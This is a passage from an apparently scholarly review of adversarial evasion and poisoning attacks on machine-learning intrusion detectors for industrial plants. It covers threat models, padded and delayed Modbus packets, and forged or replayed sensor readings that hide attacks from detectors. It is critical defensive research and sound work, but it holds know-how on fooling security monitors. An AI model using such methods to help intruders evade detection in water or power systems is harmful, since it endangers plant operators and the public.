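The headings developed from a classification that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and Huang and colleagues adopted in 2011. Its three axes are influence (whether the attacker can affect training or only the finished model's inputs), security violation (whether the attack causes missed intrusions or makes the detector unusable) and specificity (whether the attack concerns one particular intrusion or any intrusion).

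The current template keeps influence as an attacker capability, the choice between poisoning and evasion. It combines security violation and specificity into the attacker's goal. The attacker's knowledge was not a separate axis in the earlier taxonomy, but later papers gave it its own heading.

The meaning of specificity has changed. It used to separate attackers who need one particular intrusion to succeed from those who can succeed with any of many. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) calls an attack targeted if it forces one particular wrong answer, and notes that this makes no difference for a detector with only two answers. The older distinction still matters for such a detector. An intruder who must get one "open valve" command past it on one night has a harder task than an intruder who can try a thousand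 port scans and needs a single success. An operator can learn little about the first intruder's chances from an evasion rate averaged over a whole test set, because those chances depend on how the detector treats that one command.

### Five kinds of power

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) divide knowledge and capability more finely. They list five elements of a network-level detector over which an attacker may have "power": the training data, the feature set, the trained model, feedback on the detector's output, and the depth at which the attacker makes changes. They assume that the intruder already controls at least one computer inside the monitored network, so an outsider who wants to attack the water plant must first take over such a computer.

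Power over the training data means being able to read the data, write to it, or both. If the water company trained its own detector on recorded traffic, the outsider would have to find the machine that stores the recordings and get past its access controls. A careful company keeps that machine on a separate network segment. If a vendor trained the detector, the outsider would have to break into the vendor, which is harder but would put every customer of the product at risk. An intruder could also send traffic during a period that the company later uses for retraining. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this unworkable without read access, because the intruder can't tell whether the company used that traffic. That seems a little too strong, since an intruder could try it without knowing, but nobody could plan a precise attack that way.

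Some knowledge of the feature set is much easier to get than the complete list, which is about as hard to get as the model itself. Network-level detectors tend to compute similar quantities from traffic, so an outsider can guess several of the features by reading published papers. Even a stolen recording of raw packets might not reveal the full list, because the software may compute the features later. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore regard partial knowledge as realistic, and both full knowledge and complete ignorance as unlikely.

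To learn the trained model, the outsider needs administrator access to the machine that runs it and often readable source code, which a commercial product may not expose. Anyone with that much control over the detector can defeat it directly and has little reason to make subtle changes to traffic instead. This objection doesn't apply to an attacker who copies the model from a backup and has no control over the running detector, but getting the copy would probably require a second break-in.

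Apruzzese and colleagues use "oracle" for the power to submit inputs and learn the detector's verdicts. In the water plant, alarms go to the engineers, so an intruder who sends a test packet learns nothing directly. The intruder could still learn verdicts in three ways. First, the detector may block what it flags, as the controller-based framework of 2025 does with floods of traffic, and the intruder then sees which messages get through. Second, the intruder may reach the detector's logs or console, which normally only its administrator can open. Third, the intruder may buy the same commercial product and test it in private, which requires finding out which product the plant uses and imitating the plant's network. Tests on the live detector also risk setting off other defences, so a careful intruder would spread them over days or weeks.

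Unlimited testing helps an attacker a great deal. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how researchers worked out the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which any user could test on any number of web pages. The researchers then disguised a page so that its phishing score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45. They could test the filter freely because Google had to ship it to every user, whereas a plant can keep its detector on its own machine.

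Manipulation depth concerns where the attacker makes the change. Suppose the detector uses the duration of a connection. In the feature space, an experimenter overwrites the duration in a table, whereas in the problem space, an intruder has to make the malicious program pause between packets so that the connection lasts longer. Anyone who controls a computer on the plant network can add pauses, though this requires reworking the program and may slow the attack. An intruder could overwrite the number in a working plant only by controlling the software that turns traffic into features.

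This gap is narrower for process-level detectors, which Apruzzese and colleagues don't discuss. These detectors largely use the sensor readings themselves as features, so an attacker who forges a reading on an unprotected link comes close to editing the model's input.

Taking the five powers together, Apruzzese and colleagues think the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't touch the training data. They think a person of average skill could manage this at low cost. They consider attacks least realistic when they target the training data or trained model of a commercial detector, or work only in the feature space. They based this ranking on reasoning about how organisations run their detectors, not on a count of real intrusions.

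A realistic attacker can still do damage. In one experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues review, an attacker with partial knowledge of the features changed the payloads of real packets, and the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. In another, a program that could query the detector evaded it in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. A poisoning attack cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but that attacker knew every feature and could read the whole training set and add to it, a scenario Apruzzese and colleagues call unrealistic. The three experiments used different detectors and data, so we can't use these figures to work out how much more damage an attacker can do with each extra power.

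### One label, several attackers

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box each reduce these powers to a single word. Apruzzese and colleagues give as examples of a grey-box attacker one who knows some of the features and one who knows the learning algorithm but not its settings. The grey-box attacker in the Cardiff experiment holds the full dataset and knows every feature. Ennaji and colleagues, in their attack paper, discuss that experiment among the white-box studies.

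In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) computed altered samples on a substitute neural network and fed them to a Random Forest. They call this setting grey-box in their threat model and a realistic black-box scenario in their description of the method. They say the attacker trains the substitute on "similar data", but in the experiment it was trained on the same rows as the forest.

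Papers also define "black-box" differently. For Apruzzese and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector but can query it, while the black-box attacker of Erba and colleagues can't send queries. A reader who knows only that an attack works in a "grey-box" or "black-box" setting therefore can't tell whether the intruder at the water plant would need a stolen dataset, a second copy of the detector or only a textbook.

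### Seven recent statements compared

Three more recent papers assume quite different attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives the attacker full knowledge and calls this "intentionally generous to the attacker". *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) assumes an attacker who sees the detector's verdict or infers it from signs such as response time. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) assumes a non-adaptive attacker, who uses known kinds of attack and does not adjust them to the detector.

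The table lists seven threat-model statements from these papers and the one by Raj and colleagues. All seven concern network-level detectors, and none of the test data come from an industrial plant.

| Statement | Goal | Knowledge | Feedback | Where the change is made | Is the attack's effect checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, neural networks | Evasion; any wrong class counts | Full | Not needed | Features | No |
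| Raj and colleagues, Random Forest | Evasion; any wrong class counts | Features and training data, but not the model | None | Features | No |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Malicious traffic passes as benign | Full | Not needed | Features | No |
| Ennaji and colleagues, silent probing | Find the features that matter, then evade | None of the model or its training data | Verdict, or signs such as response time | Injected traffic, as stated; tested on recorded flows | No check reported |
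| Ennaji and colleagues, substitute model | Evade with samples made on a substitute | Available or synthetic data | Not needed to make the samples | As above | No check reported |
| Ennaji and colleagues, decision boundary | Find a small change that flips the verdict | None of the model or its training data | Verdict | As above | No check reported |
| Ahmad and Ahmed | Malicious traffic goes unflagged | None of the data, parameters or chosen features | None stated | Nowhere | Nothing altered to check |

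Raj and colleagues trained three detectors on about 1.2 million flows recorded from a network of internet-connected devices. A flow summarises one exchange between two machines. They altered the test flows with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature one small step in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, with the same limit on the total change. At the smallest limit, which let each feature change by a hundredth of a standard deviation, FGSM cut the Random Forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%. Their best neural network was still 95.5% accurate. They call this network convolutional but describe only fully connected layers.

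The forest's result looks like nearly complete evasion. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 0.11, almost the same as the forest's 26.8% and 0.12. The paper's remark that benign classification also failed is hard to reconcile with these scores. For the neural networks, accuracy is a weaker measure of evasion, because a port scan mistaken for another kind of scan counts as an error but would still raise an alarm.

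It isn't clear how much of the forest's collapse would carry over to another detector, because the forest's features included each flow's identifier and timestamp. Ahmad and Ahmed delete timestamps and addresses from their data because such fields can produce spurious near-perfect scores. If the forest had partly learned when the attacks occurred during the recording, a slight shift in the timestamp could undo that advantage, but an intruder couldn't exploit this in a plant.

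elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations to see whether a simple design could resist attack without any added defence. Their preferred network had one hidden layer, 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. With changes of up to half a standard deviation per feature, the attacks flipped fewer than 30% of its correct answers. The figures for two deeper ReLU networks were above 50% and 60%, even though those networks had received adversarial training. The deeper networks also used all 123 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much depth alone contributed.

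In their defence paper, Ennaji and colleagues report that silent probing cut a Random Forest's recall from 0.97 to 0.18. In silent probing, the attacker sends slightly altered traffic and watches how the system behaves to work out which features matter. Their defence adds small random changes to the features to mislead the attacker. With the defence, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, which they present as a significant improvement, but recall fell further, to 0.03. Attacks make up 143,849 of the 1,314,720 test flows, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also have 89.1% accuracy.

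The other two attacks show why the goal needs more precise wording. The samples made on a substitute model barely helped attacks get through, since recall was still 0.95, but the detector flagged 83% of the harmless flows. Under the 2006 classification, this attack makes the detector unusable, although Ennaji and colleagues describe it as successful evasion. They give the accuracy against it with the defence as 89.1% in their text and 61.5% in their table. The decision-boundary test used only 100 samples, about ten of them attacks if the reported scores are right. The recall of 0.01 reported with the defence is impossible with so few attacks, and the accuracy of 90% is again what a detector that never raised an alarm would score.

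Whether an intruder can infer the verdict from response time also depends on how the plant connects its detector. In the example plant, the network-level detector receives copies of packets, so it has no obvious way to delay the originals. The intruder would need a detector in the path of the traffic, or one that shares hardware with something the intruder can time.

Ahmad and Ahmed aim to reduce false alarms, not to resist evasion. They choose features by how far the average attack lies from the average benign flow. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, with 20 features, their method had a false alarm rate of 0.322, compared with 0.380 for an earlier method. Recall fell from 0.993 to 0.971, so the share of missed attacks roughly quadrupled, from 0.7% to 2.9%. They justify assuming a non-adaptive attacker by arguing that most malicious traffic belongs to known families. That may well be true, but the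 assumption rules out evasion, so their results aren't evidence for or against the claim that a learned detector adds an attack vector.

### What a generous threat model can prove

Raj and colleagues defend their white-box attacker as an upper bound on vulnerability, since a model that withstands this attacker must also withstand weaker ones. elShehaby and Matrawy make a similar argument for their generous assumptions. The logic is sound in one direction. Let $r(a)$ be the detector's recall when the attacker makes the change $a$, let $W$ be the set of changes open to a real attacker and let $S$ be the set open to the attacker in the test. If $W$ lies within $S$, then

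$$\min_{a \in S} r(a) \le \min_{a \in W} r(a).$$

Recall in practice therefore can't be lower than the worst recall in the test. Suppose the water plant's detector has a recall of 0.95 when nobody interferes with it. If its worst recall in the test is 0.90, a real attacker can't push it below 0.90. If the worst is 0.20 instead, a real attacker might lower recall that far or not at all, and we can't tell from the test which will happen.

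Even the sound direction depends on two conditions. One is that the test covers everything a real attacker can do. Raj and colleagues give the attacker complete knowledge of the neural networks, which is more than a real intruder has, but let it change each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. A real intruder has no such limit. A program that pauses for a minute between packets might lengthen a connection by several standard deviations, which the test does not cover.

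The other condition is that the test finds the worst change in the set. FGSM didn't. At the same limit, the best neural network kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM but only 85.4% under PGD, and a better search might lower it further.

The robustness that elShehaby and Matrawy found raises the same doubt. They attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking: where the function is flat, an attack that follows the slope of the error has no direction to take. The damaging changes may still exist, and an attacker could look for them on a substitute network with a different activation function. That attacker might do better than the white-box attacker in the test, despite knowing less about the model. Ennaji and colleagues mention in their defence paper that critics consider gradient masking superficial because adaptive attacks can get around it.

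Raj and colleagues also recommend against using a Random Forest in production because theirs failed, a conclusion the argument doesn't support. Their threat model describes the altered values as changes that an attacker "could plausibly implement", but they concede among the limitations that all the FGSM and PGD attacks produce broken packets. If so, no intruder could send them, and the forest's accuracy against a real attacker could be anywhere up to its clean score of 99.98%. The recommendation could still be right, but showing that would require a test with working traffic.

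elShehaby and Matrawy say themselves that gradient-based attacks aren't particularly practical against deployed network detectors. They cite earlier work which argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes to traffic, made without any knowledge of the model or feedback from it. Their own experiments include no such attack.

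## Can altered network traffic evade a detector and still do its work?

A network-level detector computes its features from packets, and an intruder can change only the packets. In many of the experiments described so far, researchers instead edited a table of features, often to values that no packets could produce.

### Why the numbers can't move freely

Suppose an intruder in the small water plant sends PLC 1 ten packets totaling 1,000 bytes, a mean of 100 bytes per packet. An attack method finds that the detector would accept the traffic if the mean were 120, and writes 120 into the table. If the intruder still sends ten packets, the total has to rise to 1,200 bytes. Keeping the total at 1,000 would require eight and a third packets, which is impossible. The closest the intruder can get with that total is eight packets with a mean of 125, which also changes the packet count and every feature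 that depends on it.

The intruder also controls only one direction of the traffic. A flow record usually covers both, and PLC 1 determines the length and timing of its replies. The intruder's packets must also still have their intended effect. A message that opens the inlet valve contains an operation code and the valve's address, and if the intruder changes either, the valve may stay shut.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard methods break such rules. They ran seven methods on malicious rows from NSL-KDD, an old dataset of general network traffic, and checked whether the altered rows still combined protocol, service and connection flags in a permitted way. The worst method produced invalid combinations in 80.3% of rows. Their published filter doesn't check the arithmetic between byte counts and other numbers, so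 some rows that passed may also be impossible. Most of the attacks lost between half and nearly all of their measured severity once the invalid rows were removed. Grini and colleagues consider JSMA, which the Cardiff experiment used, the most practical of the seven because it changes few features.

Some researchers now distinguish a weakness in the model from evidence that an attacker could generate the traffic. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, edit features without protocol limits and describe what they find as a weakness in the model. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies universal attacks, which apply one fixed change to many inputs, and reports that no earlier universal attack on an IDS respected the exact mathematical relations between features.

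### The formal conditions

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what a real attack requires. Let $z$ be a real object, such as a sequence of packets, and let $\varphi(z) = x$ be its features. A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model mislabel $x + \delta$. A problem-space attack needs a transformation $T$ of the object itself, and the result is generally

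$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

The term $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, the changes that come from keeping the object valid. In the example above, the intruder wanted to add 20 bytes to the mean. The two lost packets and the 5 extra bytes in the mean are side effects. Side effects may help or expose the intruder, and in general nobody can calculate which in advance.

The transformation has to meet four constraints. It must use only changes available to the attacker, preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any automatic filtering before the data reaches the model. In the water plant, the intruder can delay packets from the infected computer but not the replies from PLC 1. The valve still has to open, an engineer who reads the traffic log shouldn't notice anything odd, and the firewall has to let the packets through.

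Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack requires a feature-space attack that stays within the limits real objects impose. This condition isn't sufficient on its own, but an attack is guaranteed if the attacker also knows transformations that can produce any permitted feature change exactly. Attackers who alter images come close to meeting this second condition because they can set each pixel separately, but those who alter network traffic don't. An attacker doesn't have to meet it, though, because one workable change is enough.

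The same researchers also overcame the obstacles in another field. They transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app on average, and evaded both a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same is possible for industrial traffic.

### Delayed and padded Modbus commands

Modbus TCP is a common industrial protocol in which a SCADA server or an operator's workstation requests readings from field devices and occasionally sends them a command. Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, tested whether an intruder could disguise malicious Modbus packets without breaking them. They tried five variants: two that delay the packets, two that pad them with meaningless bytes, and one that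 does both.

The data come from CIC Modbus 2023, a simulated electrical substation in which software containers simulate the devices. The attacker controls an external device, an operator's workstation or a field device. Galli and colleagues trained a decision tree, a Random Forest and a gradient boosting model for each position. There were 45 cases in all. Their attacker knows that a learned detector is in use but doesn't know its exact features, parameters or training data, and gets no feedback. This is close to the attacker Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic.

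The table gives the range of recall across the three models, with the two versions of each change taken together.

| Attacker's position | Recall before the attack | With delays | With padding | With both | Cases below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External device | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.52 | 0.00–0.25 | 8 of 15 |
| Operator's workstation | 0.78–0.84 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.20–0.82 | 9 of 15 |
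| Field device | 0.91–0.95 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.00–0.41 | 0.27–0.62 | 14 of 15 |

Recall fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 cases, although these detectors had worked well on unaltered traffic. Their earlier precision and recall imply that they flagged fewer than 1% of the benign flows, so an operator might act on their alarms, unlike those from the Cardiff detectors. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) points out that the dataset has no labels for individual packets, and that an earlier study reached only 84.2% accuracy on it. Galli and colleagues used the dataset's documentation to label whole flows, and the detectors' scores on unaltered traffic may depend on that choice.

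The larger problem is that Galli and colleagues never sent the altered commands to a controller, real or simulated. They edited saved recordings, checked the syntax, discarded malformed messages and computed new flow records. A controller might reject a padded command whose length no longer matches its stated number of values.

The delays raise a similar doubt. Galli and colleagues delayed the malicious packets but kept the legitimate ones at their original times. If a delayed request ends up right next to the reply, the device appears to answer almost instantly in the edited recording. On a real network the reply would also come later, and the features would be different. I therefore think the near-zero recall figures for delays are less reliable than they look in the table.

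The results also show that it is hard to choose a disguise without feedback, because combining two changes can work worse than using one. An attacker at the operator's workstation used the stronger delay to cut the Random Forest's recall from its clean value of 0.83 to 0.22, but adding padding raised it back to 0.82. Galli and colleagues suggest that the combined changes resemble ordinary variation in legitimate traffic, but that would make the attack harder to detect, not easier. Side effects of the kind that Pierazzi and colleagues describe seem a better explanation.

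### Edited measurements from a smart grid

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) repeat the claim that learned detectors have "led to a new attack vector" and aim to model attacks on them realistically. They use the five attacker powers from Apruzzese and colleagues to describe an insider with administrator rights who knows the detector's features but not its model. They split the power-system recordings from the Cardiff experiment into two equal parts, one for the defender's models and one for the attacker's, so that the attacker doesn't train on the defender's rows.

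The table shows the accuracy of the three detectors. XGBoost is a gradient boosting program, and Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier.

| Detector | Before the attack | FGSM, smallest change reported | FGSM, largest change | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random Forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

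The drop in accuracy understates the damage to detection. Half of the test rows are malicious, and only those were altered. If each altered row replaced its original, recall fell by twice as many percentage points as accuracy, or about 45 points for XGBoost under the largest FGSM change. Naive Bayes was hardly a useful detector even before the attack, because guessing would score 50% on this test.

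Mutua and colleagues altered rows of sensor readings and log entries and report no altered packets, although they say their approach works in the traffic space. They did consider whether the missed attacks could still do harm, a question most of these papers leave out. In their example, the frequency readings from four relays rise from about 60 Hz to about 62 Hz. A real grid has problems above 60.3 Hz, so they are confident that the undetected attack could cause damage.

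This argument is mistaken because changing the reading that a detector receives doesn't change the grid itself. For example, it doesn't make a generator turn faster. A false reading might cause harm if it also reached the equipment that controls the grid, but the experiment doesn't include that equipment.

The example also breaks a physical relation between the features. Generators on one grid turn in step, so instruments at different points should show nearly the same frequency. The four readings were within 0.004 Hz of each other before the change, but are 0.4 Hz apart at the weakest setting in the example. They are inconsistent in the same way as a mean packet size that doesn't fit the packet count. A detector might miss this, but an engineer looking at the four values would notice it.

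### Traffic built packet by packet

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the arithmetic problem by changing the packets first and then computing the flow's features from them, so the count, total and mean always agree. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The program takes a malicious flow and changes the length, timing and control flags of one packet at a time. The reward goes up as the detector's verdict moves towards "benign" and down as the traffic departs from its original rate and size.

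They tested the method with five kinds of attack against six detectors, using three general-purpose datasets, none of them industrial. On average, 92.78% of the malicious flows that the detectors had originally caught evaded them after the changes. The rate ranged from 87% to 97% across pairs of attack and detector.

This experiment gives the attacker a lot of help. The attacker's program learns from the detector's class probabilities over about 4,000 training episodes. It also uses the detector's flow features, although under the threat model the attacker doesn't know them. In the water plant, an intruder could realistically train such a program only against a copy of the detector.

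To check that the attacks still worked, You and colleagues compared the altered traffic with the original. They list a high rate as a requirement for a password-guessing attack, yet the rate of the successful password-guessing flows differed from the original by 40% to 76% on average, depending on the detector. They think that slowing the attack down helped it to evade detection. Slower guessing may still find the password, but it would take longer. A more serious concern is that the program can add control flags to a packet, and an added "reset" flag would signal the other machine to drop the connection. You and colleagues say that protocol rules limit the changes, but they didn't send the traffic to a target, and they acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on datasets.

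*NetGuise* (2026), which covers disguising one application's traffic as another's, reports a stronger check. The altered flows are replayed through a software network testbed, with unaltered flows as a control. A replay can show that packets arrive and are still misclassified at the other end, but not that the receiving program acts on them. Showing that for Modbus would require a test in which a controller accepts the altered command and moves a valve.

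### Regular polling and missing authentication

Industrial traffic is less varied than the office traffic in most of these datasets. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* describes a typical Modbus network as one master repeatedly polling a few devices, with almost identical packet headers. An unusual packet should stand out in such traffic, so an intruder should have fewer ways to disguise an attack.

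A timing experiment gives this idea some support. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies detectors that count packets in fixed time windows. The attack shifts some packets from one window into the next without changing their contents, and it requires no knowledge of the model or queries to it. To stay inconspicuous, it never shifts a packet by more than the usual variation in that flow's timing, so it hardly changes a flow whose timing is nearly constant.

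Evasion rates on two industrial datasets varied widely. On the first, port scans and floods of traffic evaded detection about 1% of the time or less, but ransomware traffic evaded a neural network in 41% of the time windows that the network had originally flagged. On the second, a slow attack that ties up connections evaded the three models in 85% to 96% of the windows they had originally flagged. Some of these evasions occurred because the attack had emptied the window completely, so the detector had no data to classify.

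In the Modbus experiment, however, delays worked best for attackers inside the regular network, where they should have been most conspicuous. This is probably because Galli and colleagues used supervised classifiers, which may not flag a packet merely because it is odd. They didn't test a detector that models normal traffic, which is the kind that regular polling helps.

Even that kind of detector may gain little from regular traffic, because a regular pattern is also easy to copy. Ennaji and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TANTRA, which learns the timing of normal traffic from a recording and imitates it. It evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average. Those tests didn't involve Modbus polling, so it remains unclear whether regular traffic in a plant helps the detector or the attacker more.

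Galli and colleagues note that any machine with access to the industrial network can forge or replay Modbus TCP messages, because the protocol has no authentication, encryption or integrity protection. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) assumes the same weakness in its threat model, in which an adversary can inject, replay, modify or flood Modbus traffic.

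Authentication could have shut out the external device, which accounts for 8 of the 31 cases in which recall fell below 0.5. But the other 23 involve an already trusted workstation or field device, and an intruder who controls such a machine could probably use its keys too.

### Can a defender catch the altered traffic?

Galli and colleagues, Mutua and colleagues, and You and colleagues tested no defences. Ennaji and colleagues tested four monitors that check for tampering with packet timing, using traffic from a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder continued access. When the attack made small shifts, 83.6% of the altered traffic got past all four monitors. With the largest shifts, 34.0% did. At that setting the attack evaded the three classifiers in only 17% to 23% of the windows they had originally flagged, so the attacker ran a high risk of discovery for a modest gain.

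One monitor, which compares observed timing with expected timing, provided nearly all of the protection against large shifts. It let 34.3% through on its own, and adding the other three monitors improved the result by only 0.3 percentage points. An operator could leave those three out and avoid their false alarms.

Ennaji and colleagues report evasion rates but no false alarm rate for the useful monitor, so we don't know how many false alarms it would raise. If it checked one connection in the water plant every two seconds and raised a false alarm once in a thousand checks, it would raise about 43 a day. Real networks also have congestion, restarts and clocks that drift on their own, and a plant would have to measure their effect on the monitor before relying on it.

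An attacker can also trigger more alarms in a sensitive detector. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) describes how harmless packets in MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices, can be used to manipulate the false alarm rate of learned detectors. An attacker who only wants to cause false alarms avoids the main difficulty of evasion, because the packets don't have to carry a working command.

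## What can an attacker hide by falsifying sensor readings?

Against a process-level detector, an attacker can forge the readings directly instead of working through packet sizes and timing. In the worked example from the small water plant, the errors on the inflow, outflow and tank level were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their mean square was 0.09, and the alarm sounds above 0.04. Suppose the attacker reports a false level that is only 0.2 away from the predicted one. The mean square drops to

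$$\frac{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04}{3} = 0.02,$$

and the alarm stays silent while the tank overflows.

This calculation assumes that the predictions stay the same. But the network computes them from the readings, so a false level reading also changes the predicted outflow. If this raised the outflow error from 0.1 to 0.3, the mean square would be about 0.047 and the alarm would sound again.

### Readings that have to agree

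The problem is harder for an attacker who controls only part of the plant. Suppose the level sensor and the inflow meter report through PLC 1, and the outflow meter reports through PLC 2. An attacker on the link between PLC 1 and the SCADA server can forge the level and the inflow, but the server still receives the true outflow.

The simplest forgery is a replay attack, in which the attacker sends readings recorded earlier. Suppose that yesterday a tank's transfer pump was off and two litres a second flowed in, so the tank gained 120 litres a minute. Today the pump is running and removes water as fast as it enters. If the attacker replays yesterday's level readings, the detector receives readings of a rising water level while as much water leaves as enters. Each reading is normal on its own, but the combination is impossible. Erba and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly.

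Their 2020 paper lists four requirements for a concealment attack. The attacker can usually forge only some of the readings, and the forged ones must fit both the other readings and the recent past. The forgery must reduce the reconstruction error, whereas most attack methods from image recognition change the label a classifier assigns. The forged readings must also be ready before the next reading is due, because the plant's state keeps changing.

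### Which attackers, and which data?

Erba and colleagues vary which of the plant's values the attacker can read and forge. An unconstrained attacker reads and forges every value on its way to the SCADA server. A partially constrained attacker reads every value but can forge only some, for example those from one pumping station. A fully constrained attacker has taken over one station and can read and forge only that station's values.

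They combine these positions with two levels of knowledge. The white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. For each set of readings, this attacker finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the copy classifies the readings as normal or time runs out. The black-box attacker has no copy and instead trains an autoencoder on recordings of normal traffic. During the attack, the autoencoder shifts the disturbed readings back towards values seen in normal operation.

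The black-box attacker can't test forged readings on the real detector because they might set off an alarm. The white-box attacker can test them safely on a private copy of the detector, but must obtain that copy first.

The experiments use two datasets. The first, BATADAL, comes from a detection competition held in 2016 and 2017, and *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) calls it the most widely cited benchmark for attacks on water distribution systems. It simulates a network called C-Town, with 43 variables for tank levels, pressures, flows and the states of pumps and a valve. The data cover a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The organisers had already concealed many of the attacks by hand, so Erba and colleagues simulated them again without concealment.

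WADI, the real testbed in Singapore, has elevated reservoirs, consumer tanks and three PLCs. Its recordings cover 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks. Erba and colleagues used 82 of its sensors and left out the part of the plant that only recycles the water.

### What happened to recall

The table gives the recall of the main target detector. Without concealment it was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

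| Readings the attacker can forge | BATADAL, replay | BATADAL, white-box | BATADAL, black-box | WADI, replay | WADI, white-box | WADI, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (43 or 82) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Nearly all (40 or 80) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| About half (20 or 40) | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Ten, best case | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
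| Four, best case | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the best-known result, forging four of the 82 sensors on WADI cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The detector had already missed 32 of every 100 attack samples, so the forgery hid another 56.

Those four sensors are a best case for the attacker. Erba and colleagues first ran the attack without limits, noted which readings it changed most often, and then let it change only those. They chose the sensors separately for each physical attack, so the result doesn't show that one fixed set of four could hide every attack. A real attacker can falsify only the sensors on whichever link or device is vulnerable. The attacker also needs a copy of the detector to achieve this result. Without one, falsifying four well-chosen sensors cut recall to 0.27.

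Falsifying four sensors can be enough to avoid an alarm. The alarm rule averages the squared errors, so removing a few large errors can bring the mean below the threshold even if dozens of smaller ones remain.

Replay attacks had more mixed results than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that they perform badly when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, a figure that Ennaji and colleagues repeated in 2026. That is accurate for the middle of the range. With 25 of the 43 BATADAL readings replayed, recall rose to 0.94, so the replay made the attack easier to detect. But replaying 40 readings, or 93%, still reduced recall to 0.25. On WADI, replaying just three well-chosen sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.40. A very small replay can apparently remove the largest errors without creating many contradictions.

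The results for one PLC are more useful to an operator, because the network's layout determines which sensors the attacker can falsify. On WADI, replay barely helped the attacker, while the white-box forgery did as well as it had with four hand-picked sensors. On BATADAL, all three methods gave nearly the same recall, even though replay needs neither a copy of the detector nor a neural network.

A fully constrained black-box attacker, who also has to train the autoencoder on that one PLC's readings, reduced recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. This is probably the most realistic attacker in the paper. The detector still caught roughly two thirds of the attack samples it would have caught otherwise.

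The black-box attacker doesn't need much data. On WADI, an attacker with 5% of the normal recording, or about 16 hours, lowered average recall to 0.24, while one with the full recording lowered it only to 0.31. Erba and colleagues suggest that the plant is easy to learn because it is small and repetitive. They drew the 5% at random, though, and an attacker who listens for 16 hours in a row may see less of the plant's normal variation.

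The same forgeries worked on two other neural networks: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier readings, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in the data. Forging all BATADAL readings cut recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the CNN. Forging four cut it to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. This isn't very surprising, because the attacker's autoencoder learns what normal operation looks like, and all three detectors had learned the same thing from the same plant. Replacing one reconstruction-based detector with another is therefore unlikely to help much.

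### From edited recordings to a working network

Erba and colleagues also tried their attacks on the WADI testbed while it was running. They disturbed the process in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when they were not concealed and none when they were. In the seven hours before that, with no disturbance, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, which is almost 5% of the time.

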